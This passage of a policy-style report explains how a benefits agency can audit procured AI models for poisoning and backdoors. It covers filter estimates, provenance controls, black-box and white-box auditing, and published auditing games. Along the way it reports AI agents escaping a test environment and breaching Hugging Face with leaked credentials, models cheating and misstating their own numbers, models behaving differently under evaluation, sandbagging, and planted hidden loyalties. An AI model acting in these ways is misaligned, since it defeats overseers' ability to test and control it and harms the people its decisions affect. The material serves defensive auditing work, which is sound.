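Developers run filters over their training data to remove suspicious documents. Banerjee and Aarne estimate how good a filter would have to be. If *n* poisoned tokens must reach the model and the filter removes a share *d* of all poison, the attacker has to get *n* / (1 − *d*) tokens into the unfiltered data. The estimate then runs as follows:

1. They take 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens.
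2. A filter that removes 99.9% lets through one poisoned token in a thousand, so 287 million must enter.
3. A model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens for each, learns from 100 trillion tokens.
4. The attacker therefore needs about 0.00029% of the data. If the filter removes only 99%, 29 million tokens are enough, or 0.000029%.

Souly and colleagues give a higher average of 1,680 tokens per document, which raises the result for the better filter to 420 million tokens, or 0.00042%. The difference doesn't affect the argument.

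Banerjee and Aarne conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters let enough poison through. They are right, but the tiny percentage understates how much the filter helps. The poisoning study implies that the number of documents is what matters, and the filter raises the number an attacker must place from 250 to 250,000. A lone prankster would struggle to place that many, but a state might not. Banerjee describes Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites that have published millions of articles designed for AI web crawlers. However, he found no good evidence that these articles had entered training data and changed how a model behaves.

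The estimate also extrapolates to 5 trillion parameters, about 385 times the largest size tested in the study. It ignores clean data that the filter removes by mistake, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge. A filter that wrongly discarded 1% of clean text would remove a trillion tokens, giving the supplier a strong incentive to loosen it. More seriously, no filter has a single detection rate for every kind of poison. In one experiment they cite, *Phantom Transfer*, a language model acting as the filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even when researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Against data like that, *d* could be close to zero.

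An agency should ask for the filter's detection rate on each kind of poisoned data the supplier has tested, and for the share of clean data the filter wrongly removes. It need not insist on seeing the filter itself. A supplier has good reason to keep the details secret, because an attacker who knows them can write poisoned documents that get through.

### Protecting data after collection

Filters deal with poisoned data that comes from outside, but an insider can add poisoned examples after the filter has run. Most of the controls Banerjee and Aarne recommend against this are already used in ordinary record-keeping.

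The supplier records the source address of each document and when it was collected, because a web page may change the next day. For synthetic data, meaning text that another model generated, the supplier records which model produced each sample, because a model can pass on its traits through data that seems unrelated to them. This effect is called subliminal learning. Researchers prompted a model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same base model, so a supplier should be most careful with data generated by earlier versions of its own model.

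The supplier then records a hash of each file for later comparison and puts the files in write-once storage, where they can be read but not changed. Since the supplier still has to filter and reformat the data, it keeps a transformation log that lists each operation, who ran it, and the hashes before and after. If the hash after one operation doesn't match the hash before the next, someone changed the data in between. This doesn't show that the data was clean when it arrived, but it lets investigators work out later whether a bad document was in the set and which step let it through.

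Two people should approve every change to a dataset or a filter. This stops a single bribed engineer, but it does little against an executive both approvers report to.

The supplier can also plant known bad samples to test whether a filter still works, which would expose an insider who had quietly weakened it. A test with 100 samples will usually find no misses, whether the filter misses one in a thousand or five in a thousand. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below one in a thousand, the supplier needs about 3,000 samples and no misses. It should run the test on a separate copy of the data, so that no missed sample ends up in the training set, and vary the samples so that an insider can't tune the filter to catch only those. The test covers only the kinds of poisoning the supplier thought of.

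These controls slow developers down, and Banerjee and Aarne expect this to discourage adoption. An agency that wants them will probably have to require them in the contract and pay for them.

### Hosted, open-weight and fine-tuned models

The way an agency gets a model determines how much of this evidence it can check. With a closed hosted model, the supplier keeps the weights on its own computers and the agency sends requests over a network. The agency can't calculate a hash of the weights, keep a copy or examine the internal computations, so nearly everything it knows about the model's origin comes from the supplier's documents. A large supplier may well protect its weights better than a benefits office could, but the agency has to trust the supplier on that too, unless an outside auditor has checked the protections.

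Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The agency can hash the files, keep them for years and run white-box tests, and the developer can't change the agency's copy remotely. But open weights seldom come with open training data. The Pythia models, which Souly and colleagues used for some experiments, are an exception. Their developers released the complete code and intermediate checkpoints, which let Souly and colleagues resume training from the halfway point. The Pythia model they used has 6.9 billion parameters, which is enough for research but far behind current commercial systems. An agency will rarely find a leading model that comes with a full history.

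The example agency is somewhere between these cases. Its supplier delivers the weights under licence, so the agency can check the files but has to rely on the supplier's account of how they were produced.

If the agency fine-tunes a model on its own past claims, it needs the same records it would need from a supplier: the training code and the hashes of the base model, the examples and the result. A large set of examples offers less protection than it might seem to. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack's success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. A clerk who could slip a few hundred false decisions into the agency's archive might therefore do as much harm in a large set as in a small one. Training on honest claims may also fail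 to remove a backdoor in the base model, since clean training weakened the backdoor only slowly in the language-switching experiment.

### The Hugging Face breach

Agencies and suppliers often get open-weight models and datasets from Hugging Face, which runs a large public repository. In July 2026 an intruder broke into the company's internal systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the machines that process datasets. The intruder then reached several internal clusters, a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials.

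The intruder turned out to be a group of AI agents from OpenAI. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and were looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Most ran an unreleased research model, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, all with write access.

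Neither company has reported a poisoned model as a result. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its published software was clean. On 27 July it published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents had gained write access to Hugging Face's source code. A review found no unauthorised changes, and the published packages matched their expected hashes, but no outside forensic team had confirmed this when noze wrote.

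Matching hashes are good evidence that nobody altered Hugging Face's own packages, because the company knows what those packages should contain. The evidence is weaker for models uploaded by users, since Hugging Face can't always tell what a user meant to upload. Someone with a stolen write credential could replace a model in its owner's name, and the replacement would look like a routine update.

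An agency should get the expected hash directly from the developer, since an intruder who can replace a file may also be able to replace the hash beside it. It should download a fixed version once, check it and keep its own copy, instead of fetching the latest version whenever the system starts. Because the breach began with a dataset that ran code, staff should first open new files on an isolated machine that holds no credentials. An agency that downloaded a model between 9 and 13 July, while the agents were active, can resolve most of its doubts by comparing its copy's hash with the developer's.

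### Buying from several suppliers

If no supplier can fully prove where its model came from, an agency might buy from more than one. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy from several developers and have staff use the models to check each other's work, so that one compromised developer doesn't compromise everything. They say this would ensure that the other developer's models are trustworthy, but that would be true only if nothing could compromise both developers.

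Suppose each of two suppliers has a 2% chance of delivering a tampered model. If the risks are independent, the chance that both do is 0.04%. If there is also a 1% chance that something they share is poisoned, the chance that both models are compromised is at least 1%, or 25 times as high. Suppliers may share public web pages, data contractors, software libraries, or even an open-weight base model sold under two brand names. Since the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their proportion of the training data, one batch of a few hundred could in principle affect every developer that collects it. Two models with the same backdoor would agree with each other, and a reviewer comparing them could mistake that agreement for confirmation.

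If the second release also stays the same for six months, evaluating it adds about another 8 cents a claim, not counting the cost of running a second model and training staff to use it. Someone also has to review the claims on which the models disagree. If two models that haven't been tampered with disagree on 4% of claims, that makes 800 a day, and a hidden rule that misdirected one claim in a thousand would add only about 20. To find those, analysts would have to look for a pattern, such as one employer or bank that turns up too often.

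For a system that needs strict checks, a second supplier is probably worth the money, partly because the agency can switch to it if it comes to distrust the first. But the agency should compare the two products' component inventories before it pays. If both products come from the same base model, a second licence adds very little protection against poisoning in that model, and the money would be better spent examining the model closely.

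## Test by questioning the model

An agency that has checked where a model came from still has to find out what the model does. If it rents a hosted model, it can often run only black-box tests. These are quick to run. At its normal rate, the example system would process 10,000 test claims in half a day.

### A plan to fix in advance

The agency should write its test plan before the release arrives, and record a hash of the test cases and the pass marks. Nobody can then quietly drop a case that the model failed or loosen a limit that it missed. A plan for the example agency might look like this:

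| Test | What the testers do | Result that blocks deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | Submit 10,000 claims drawn at random from past ones, with identities changed | Any output that breaks a fixed rule, such as fast approval without proof of identity |
| Matched cases | Submit the same claim twice, changing only who benefits | A difference that returns with fresh claims and that no benefit rule explains |
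| Trigger search | Vary dates, names, wording and formats that should make no difference | One irrelevant detail that reliably changes the category |
| Automated audit | Let another model invent claims and adapt them to the answers | A problem that a person has reproduced |
| Secret test set | Submit cases that the supplier has never seen | Clearly worse results than on cases the supplier has seen |

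Any of these results should stop the release until someone explains it. The testers don't have to prove tampering, because a model that sorts people by the name of their bank is unfit for use whether the cause is a bribed engineer or a bug. Any language model will make some ordinary misjudgements in 10,000 claims, so the contract should set a separate limit for those.

Matched cases are the best way to expose favouritism, because a slanted decision usually comes with a plausible reason and only a comparison reveals the slant. The testers take a past claim and make two copies that differ only in one detail, such as the clinic that wrote the medical letter. If the benefit rules treat the clinics alike, both copies should get the same decision. Since a model's outputs can vary at random, the testers also submit identical copies to measure how often the decision changes by chance.

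Suppose they submit 2,000 pairs, and the two copies get different categories in 40 of them. If the model favours neither clinic, those 40 should split about evenly. A split at least as lopsided as 31 to 9 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. But if an agency tests 200 clinics that the model treats fairly, and investigates every split with less than a 5% chance of occurring, it will flag about ten of them by chance. The plan therefore requires the difference to appear again with fresh claims.

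Choosing which names to test is harder than doing the arithmetic. A model that favors a particular bank would pass every comparison between clinics. The testers should first consider who could tamper with the model and what they would want. They should then test the names of the supplier and its investors, ministers and their parties, large employers, landlords, and the banks and clinics that appear in many claims.

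A trigger search has to check far more possibilities, because almost any detail could be the trigger. Testers can vary the system date, the spelling of a name, the language or the order of the attachments one at a time, but they can't test every combination. Thirty yes-or-no details make 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and more than a billion complete combinations. A dozen well-chosen test claims can cover every pair but may miss a trigger that needs three details at once.

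Automated auditing agents, which are language models that run the tests themselves, can search more flexibly. In Petri, an open-source example, one model holds conversations with the target and others score the transcripts. At the example agency, an auditing agent might find that a change of employer moved a claim to fast approval, then use the next hundred claims to work out why. The agent should come from a different supplier and a different base model than the target, because if both share a poisoned source, the agent could miss the fault.

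People still have to check what such tools report, and the target's own explanations can mislead them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) describes reading runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong, but a closer look showed that the model had misstated numbers in its own code. Testers at a benefits agency should likewise compare the category with the claim itself and give little weight to the stated reason.

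A secret test set may not stay secret once it is used, because cases sent to a hosted model pass through the supplier's computers, where a dishonest supplier could keep them. The agency should reserve some unused cases for each release and retire the ones it has used. It should also send them from the usual accounts, in the usual format and at the usual hours, because 10,000 claims from a new account at midnight are easy to recognise as a test. The example agency has the weights and can run its tests in-house, so it can keep its cases secret unless it sends failed ones to the supplier for diagnosis.

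### How much a clean run is worth

Suppose the agency submits its 10,000 ordinary cases and none of the outputs breaks a fixed rule. Such failures may still happen, but the clean run limits how common they can be:

1. Call the true failure rate *p*. One test passes with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, all *n* of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
2. Find the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance: (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
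3. Take the natural logarithm of both sides: *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
4. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, the 95% upper bound is about 0.03%, which at the example agency means up to six claims a day, or 180 a month. If the true rate were higher, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty. The probability that the model is sound also depends on how likely tampering was before testing, so a clean run doesn't mean that probability is 95%.

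One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so an agency that reruns the tests after a failure and reports only the clean second run exaggerates what it knows. The bound also covers only failures that the testers notice. If they overlook one in five, the bound rises from six claims a day to seven and a half.

It is easy to write test cases that are not independent. Testers who write 1,000 claims and reword each one ten times have 10,000 cases, but only 1,000 independent tests if the reworded copies of each claim always pass or fail together. The bound is then 0.3%, or 60 claims a day.

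The tests must also resemble the real work. If a tenth of real claims arrive as scanned letters but every test case is a typed form, a clean run doesn't support a conclusion about all 2,000 daily claims. Drawing test cases at random from recent claims solves much of this problem, but the sample won't include claims that an attacker has yet to write.

### Rare triggers and the Hot Lotto fraud

Suppose a backdoor responds to a detail that appears in one claim per million. If testers try 10,000 random claims, the chance that at least one contains the detail is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. For a 95% chance, they would need to test about three million claims, as many as the agency receives in 150 days.

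A trigger that rare would do little harm if it appeared only by accident, in about seven claims a year. But a fraud ring that knows the trigger can put it into 500 claims in the week after deployment. The bound of six claims a day would then be useless, because it holds only if future claims resemble the ones the agency tested.

Eddie Tipton defrauded American state lotteries in this way, using software much simpler than a language model. He was information security director at the Multi-State Lottery Association, which ran games including Hot Lotto for a group of states, and he wrote software for the computers that drew the winning numbers. A testing laboratory had certified the software, but it contained code that made it choose numbers by a method he could predict on three dates a year, if the date fell on a Wednesday or Saturday and the draw took place in the evening. On average, fewer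 than one of those dates a year fell on a Wednesday or Saturday.

Anyone who tested the outputs on another day would have seen a number generator working normally. Even on the evening when the numbers were predictable, ordinary statistical tests would probably have found nothing, because they check for numbers that come up too often, and a predictable sequence can look random.

On Wednesday, 29 December 2010, a ticket that Tipton had bought won a $16.5 million Hot Lotto jackpot. He was caught after lawyers tried to claim the prize for an anonymous trust. The lottery refused to pay without knowing who had bought the ticket, and investigators released video from the shop. They later found the hidden code on a computer that Wisconsin had used for its draws, recreated an old draw and got the same winning numbers. Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017 and received a sentence of up to 25 years.

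Running the program exposed the fraud once investigators had read the code and knew which date to set. Nobody can read a trigger from a language model's weights as directly, although auditors with internal access have other ways to look for one. As an easy precaution against date triggers, the agency can run some of its tests with the system clock set to future dates, such as paydays, elections and the last day of the supplier's contract.

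### Models that recognise a test

A hidden behaviour can also depend on whether a test is under way. Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions when their software detected laboratory conditions. A test can give a language model far more clues, such as invented names, oddly tidy documents or a situation that seems too tempting.

Current models often pick up on these clues. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At least one Chinese model also shows this ability. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness.

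A model's ability to recognize a test matters to an auditor if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. In a task that tempted models to cheat, peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, but the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

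OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models acting as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's correct purpose or a wrong one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

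Anthropic has looked for the same effect by reading its models' internal computations. These readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

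These findings concern models with no known tampering. If a sound model looks worse in tests than in use, the agency loses some time and money. A tampered model that behaves well only in tests is far more dangerous, because its failure rate in tests is zero whatever its rate in real use. Even ten million tests would put a tight bound only on its failure rate in tests. Comparing the live service with a reference copy would not help either, since both contain the same hidden behaviour.

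The agency can make its tests harder to recognise by mixing them with live claims, as long as a safeguard prevents test claims from being paid. It can also give the model an equal mixture of real and test claims and ask which are which. A score near 50% suggests that the model can't tell them apart, although a tampered model might give false answers here too.

### An audit of models with a planted loyalty

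The bounds above apply to random test cases, not to auditors who question a model directly and try to make it reveal what it hides. Lamerton and Roger studied this kind of questioning on models whose loyalty they had planted themselves, so they could check every audit against the truth. They used versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The altered models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action for one politician's benefit, but only if the user already seemed inclined towards it. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met these conditions, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

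The audit used five methods with prompts written in advance. The researchers asked the model directly about its loyalties, wrote the opening of a confession for it to finish, did the same with a page of supposedly private notes, gave it text without the usual chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. They ran each method's ten prompts three times, producing 30 responses for every combination of method, model and level of knowledge. They also ran 20 automated audits with Petri for each model at each level.

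| Level | What the auditor knows | Prompts written in advance | Automated audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | No detections | No reliable difference from unaltered models |
| 2 | Also that models can have secret loyalties | No detections | No reliable difference |
| 3 | Also the condition that activates this one | No detections | No reliable difference |
| 4 | The principal, but not the condition | 0% to 17%, depending on method and model | Little or no difference |
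| 5 | Both the principal and the condition | 18% in a separate run of 50 on the 7-billion model | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations |

Knowing the condition didn't help the auditor without the principal's name. Once the auditor had the name, direct questions worked best, exposing the loyalty in five of 30 responses from the 7-billion-parameter model and three of 30 from each of the other two. Asking the models to finish a confession or a page of private notes exposed nothing. Lamerton and Roger also trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on data with a smaller share of poisoned examples, and no method exposed the loyalty in more than one of 30 responses from those versions.

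Thirty responses are too few to rank the methods. By the rule of three, no detections in 30 is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%, and five detections in 30 could reflect a rate from about 7% to 34%. Three runs of the same prompt are also not fully independent. But the three main models produced no detections in 1,350 responses across the first three levels, so probably none of the methods worked well there.

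False alarms were common too, because models often invent loyalties when asked leading questions. A language model acting as judge flagged 106 responses as detections, but the researchers confirmed only 71 of them on reading. In the automated audits at level 5, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20 conversations before anyone had altered it. If an agency asks its model whom it serves and receives a name, the answer is only a lead to follow up with matched cases.

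Matched cases worked in the study when the auditor knew what to look for. The rate at level 5 was 18% for the real principal and between 4% and 8% when four other politicians were substituted. An auditor without a tip could in theory repeat this comparison for every plausible principal and condition, which Lamerton and Roger consider prohibitively expensive. Testing 50 names under 40 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 40,000 conversations. A national government could probably afford that for an important system, but it would be harder to ensure that the 40 conditions included the right one.

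Inspecting the training data worked better than questioning the models. A language model read 100 random conversations from each training set and rated them from 1 to 5 for concern. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at about 3%, one of three was. Finding even one poisoned conversation would be reason enough to investigate. But samples of 100 from these sets would contain about twelve, six and three poisoned conversations on average, so the top rating probably missed more than half.

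The data check was also easier than it would be in practice. Souly and colleagues' attacks worked with poison making up such a small share of the data that 100 random documents would almost never include any. Most readers would notice the poisoned conversations in this study because they encouraged political extremism, but a false decision in an archive of benefit claims looks like all the others.

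Other features of the experiment could have made the audits either too easy or too hard. The largest model was small compared with those that governments now buy. The planted behaviour was fragile. In the versions with less poison, it appeared in only three of 300 automated audits, all at level 5, so some audits may have failed because there was little to detect. A well-funded attacker might produce a more reliable loyalty. The auditing effort was also modest, at ten prompts per method, whereas a professional team might spend weeks on one system. The study is strong evidence against brief questioning without a lead, but much weaker evidence about long, well-funded black-box audits.

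### Problems that black-box tests can find

Black-box tests remain good at finding behaviour that is frequent and visible in the outputs. A hidden rule that misdirected one claim in a hundred would affect about 100 of the 10,000 ordinary cases, and matched cases could then show who gained. If someone added a sentence to the system prompt that cast suspicion on one kind of claim, a few dozen matched pairs should be enough to expose it. Ordinary cases would also reveal the damage that crude edits to the weights tend to leave. An even simpler test would have caught ICE's altered risk tool, because anyone who submitted a hundred low-risk cases would have noticed that it never recommended release.

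They also help testers follow up a suspicion. If a whistleblower names a company, or an analyst notices that one bank appears too often among fast approvals, testers can write a few thousand matched claims involving that name and have results within a day.

To evade the tests, an attacker must keep his trigger rare in ordinary claims, so he can't easily turn the model against everyone in a region that votes for the opposition. He can still put the trigger in claims that he writes or handles, which is enough for a fraud ring. An agency with a limited budget should therefore spend most of it on matched cases for those most likely to benefit from tampering, and very little on asking the model about its loyalties.

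## Test with access to the weights and training data

Because the example agency holds the weights under licence, its auditors can examine the model's internal computations as well as its outputs. As the model processes a claim, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A hidden behaviour that does not appear in the outputs during a test may still leave a trace in the activations, the weights or the training examples that produced it. The supplier keeps the training data, so the auditors' access to it depends on the contract.

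### Searching the training data

Searching for a particular subject works much better than reading documents at random. A keyword search finds exact names, and a semantic search finds passages with a similar meaning in different words. Both return a ranked list for a person to read.

Suppose matched cases suggest that the model favours one bank. The auditor searches the fine-tuning data and finds 400 past claims that mention the bank, of which 380 (95%) were approved fast. If only 70% of otherwise similar claims were approved fast, someone may have planted false decisions, and the transformation log should show who added them. The search fails if the supplier leaves out a file or if nobody thinks to look for that bank. It is also poor at finding examples that look harmless one at a time, like the number sequences that passed on a preference for owls.

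### Comparing the model with its earlier version

Suppliers often make a new version by training an old one further, so an auditor who has both can concentrate on what changed. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this with the scores, called logits, that a model gives to every possible next token:

1. Run both versions on the same ordinary text, such as random web pages.
2. At each position, subtract the old version's score for each token from the new version's.
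3. Keep the tokens whose scores rose most, and count how often each one appears across the whole text.
4. Read the most frequent tokens as clues to what the further training taught.

A model fine-tuned on cake baking may give "cake" a higher score than the old version did, even in unrelated text. Subtracting the old version's scores from the new version's can reveal such changes. On a model with 52 planted biases, one pass turned up words related to more than a third of them. The method needs both versions' scores but not their weights, so even the supplier of a hosted model could allow it. But someone still has to work out what behaviour the words indicate, and some behaviours show up only if the text includes the right language or subject. The subtraction may also hide a backdoor that was already in the old version.

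*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that compares weights without running the suspect model. It needs the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it, and it outputs the token most likely to belong to the trigger. Its output was correct for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models with roughly 360 million parameters each. But Khilar found that a trainer who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Model size may be another obstacle. Khilar cites TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, which concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

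A language model can also review the changes. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a reviewing model read a one-page summary of how each update had altered the weights. In a small experiment on models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, it flagged all nine backdoored updates to each model and none of the 27 clean ones. Elsewhere in the study, it missed seven backdoors and raised 12 false alarms. Five of the missed backdoors were in updates with 4% poisoned examples, whose summaries showed only a line or two of evidence. An attacker might need to poison a much smaller share of the examples.

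### Reading activations with probes

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The best-known study of probes for backdoors built on the 2024 sleeper-agent experiment. In that experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally when the year in the prompt was 2023 and harmfully when it was 2024. The backdoor survived ordinary safety training, so an agency can't assume that a supplier's usual safety training would remove one.

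Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues tried to detect the behaviour from the activations, in a study that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes. The method takes little data:

1. Write a few contrasting prompts, such as a question answered "yes" and the same question answered "no".
2. Record the activations at the last token of each prompt, and average them separately for the two answers.
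3. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction, *u*.
4. For a new input with activations *h*, multiply each number in *h* by the matching number in *u* and add up the results. A high total suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes reached an AUROC above 99%, even though the prompts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Leaving both out is important because a real auditor wouldn't know them. An AUROC above 99% means that a probe has a more than 99% chance of scoring a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one.

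It is doubtful whether this success carries over to real tampering. The researchers had planted a crude behaviour with a clear trigger, and the signal may be weaker in another family of models or absent if an attacker prepared for a known probe. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites evidence that models may represent different kinds of deception differently, so a probe for one kind could miss another. A harmful tendency that arose by accident might not resemble any of these kinds. A probe also has nothing to detect if no test claim contains the trigger, so it may be more useful on live claims than in a test before deployment.

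A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many bad runs when its false-alarm rate is kept low. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that looks for falsification by AI agents. When set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the bad runs. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. Suppose these rates held at the example agency and a hidden rule affected 20 of the day's 20,000 claims. The 2% setting would catch about 11 of the 20 and raise about 400 false alarms, while the 1% setting would catch about four and raise about 200.

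### Breaking activations into features

A single number in an activation usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so it reveals little by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation *h* as a sum of features from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, and each *a* is that feature's strength. For any one input, nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages in which it is active. The auditor gets a list of the active features for each piece of text and looks for any that don't belong, such as a feature for the supplier's chief executive that is active on an injured man's claim.

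The method needs the weights, a sparse autoencoder trained for that model, and someone to interpret the lists. It fails if the autoencoder has no feature for the hidden behaviour or if a feature is labelled wrongly. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), features separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers. A feature that detected a trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching that feature off may not make a model safe.

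*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training a language model to answer questions in plain words about another model's activations, which avoids the need to read long lists. These oracles beat earlier white-box tools on all three tests of hidden knowledge, but matched or beat the best black-box method on only two.

### The 2025 auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a hidden objective with methods like these. They trained a version of Claude to please reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, at the expense of what users wanted. They taught the model that these graders had 52 biases, all of them invented, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and trained it to conceal its objective.

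Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. The three teams that had the weights and samples of the training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only send requests to the model and failed to find it. Marks told VentureBeat that teams spend "a few days" on such audits, and Kocher and colleagues put the unsuccessful effort at tens of researcher-hours.

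The losing team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show that the other teams succeeded because they had the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes the successes largely to the data samples.

The game also does not give a general detection rate. Even if the three winning teams were a random sample of all auditors, a true success rate as low as 37% would produce three wins out of three about 5% of the time. Testing more teams would narrow the range of plausible rates, but only for this model and this objective. To estimate a rate for tampered models in general, researchers need many models with different hidden behaviours. They also need clean models, which this game lacked, to measure how often auditors wrongly report hidden behaviour.

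People can't replay a game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) avoided this by giving the same game to AI agents with chat, data search and interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The interpretability tools and semantic search of the data were key to finding the objective. The researchers had developed the agents on this game, which may have inflated both figures.

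### Success rates and false alarms in later tests

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test. It uses 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour per run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

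The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without access to the weights. White-box tools did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but on other models they barely changed it or lowered it. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, but it found the bias in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools.

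These results do not justify refusing access to the weights. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer models have surpassed, and it often ignored or misread good evidence. None of the tools searched the training data or compared the model with an earlier version. But an agency that pays for white-box work should also pay for a broad black-box search, and the auditor should show that the white-box tools improve on it.

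AuditBench gives no false-alarm rate, because it has no clean models and lets auditors make nine wrong guesses without penalty. False alarms were the main problem in a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with partners. In the game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors examined five models, some of which hid their abilities on certain tests. At a benefits agency, such a model might recognise fraud but let it through. After spending up to 160 person-hours studying outputs and using probes, the auditors had classified one model correctly, missed one that was hiding its abilities and wrongly flagged all three clean ones. Harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, set off the probes.

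The auditors then had up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and they classified two of five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of the models that were holding back, but it also improved some clean ones. Such training is therefore more useful for removing this fault than for proving that a model had it.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result on an easier problem, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. One researcher working from automated black-box audits identified all three saboteurs and both clean models within two hours. But the automated agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three, because only a few of the thousands of conversations were damning. The researcher found the other two by reading the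 conversations with the worst scores, a method any agency can copy.

Detection rates also depend on the kind of behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested auditing agents on clinical models with planted biases. The agents found racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias. For an agency worried mainly about bias against older claimants, an average success rate would therefore overstate how well the agents work.

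Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner looks for triggers that a model has memorised. It samples text from the model, picks out recurring strings and ranks them by their effect on the model. The scanner works well on fixed triggers with fixed outputs. But in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), where the trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, only one of 512 sampled texts was related to it.

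| Test | Access | Hidden behaviours found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks game | Weights and data samples | By 3 of 3 teams | No clean models |
| Marks game | Outputs | By 0 of 1 team | No clean models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | Outputs | In 35.5% of runs | No clean models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | Outputs | In 58.0% of runs | No clean models |
| Taylor and colleagues, before training | Outputs and activations | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
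| Treutlein and colleagues | Mainly outputs | 3 of 3, not concealed | 0 of 2 |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
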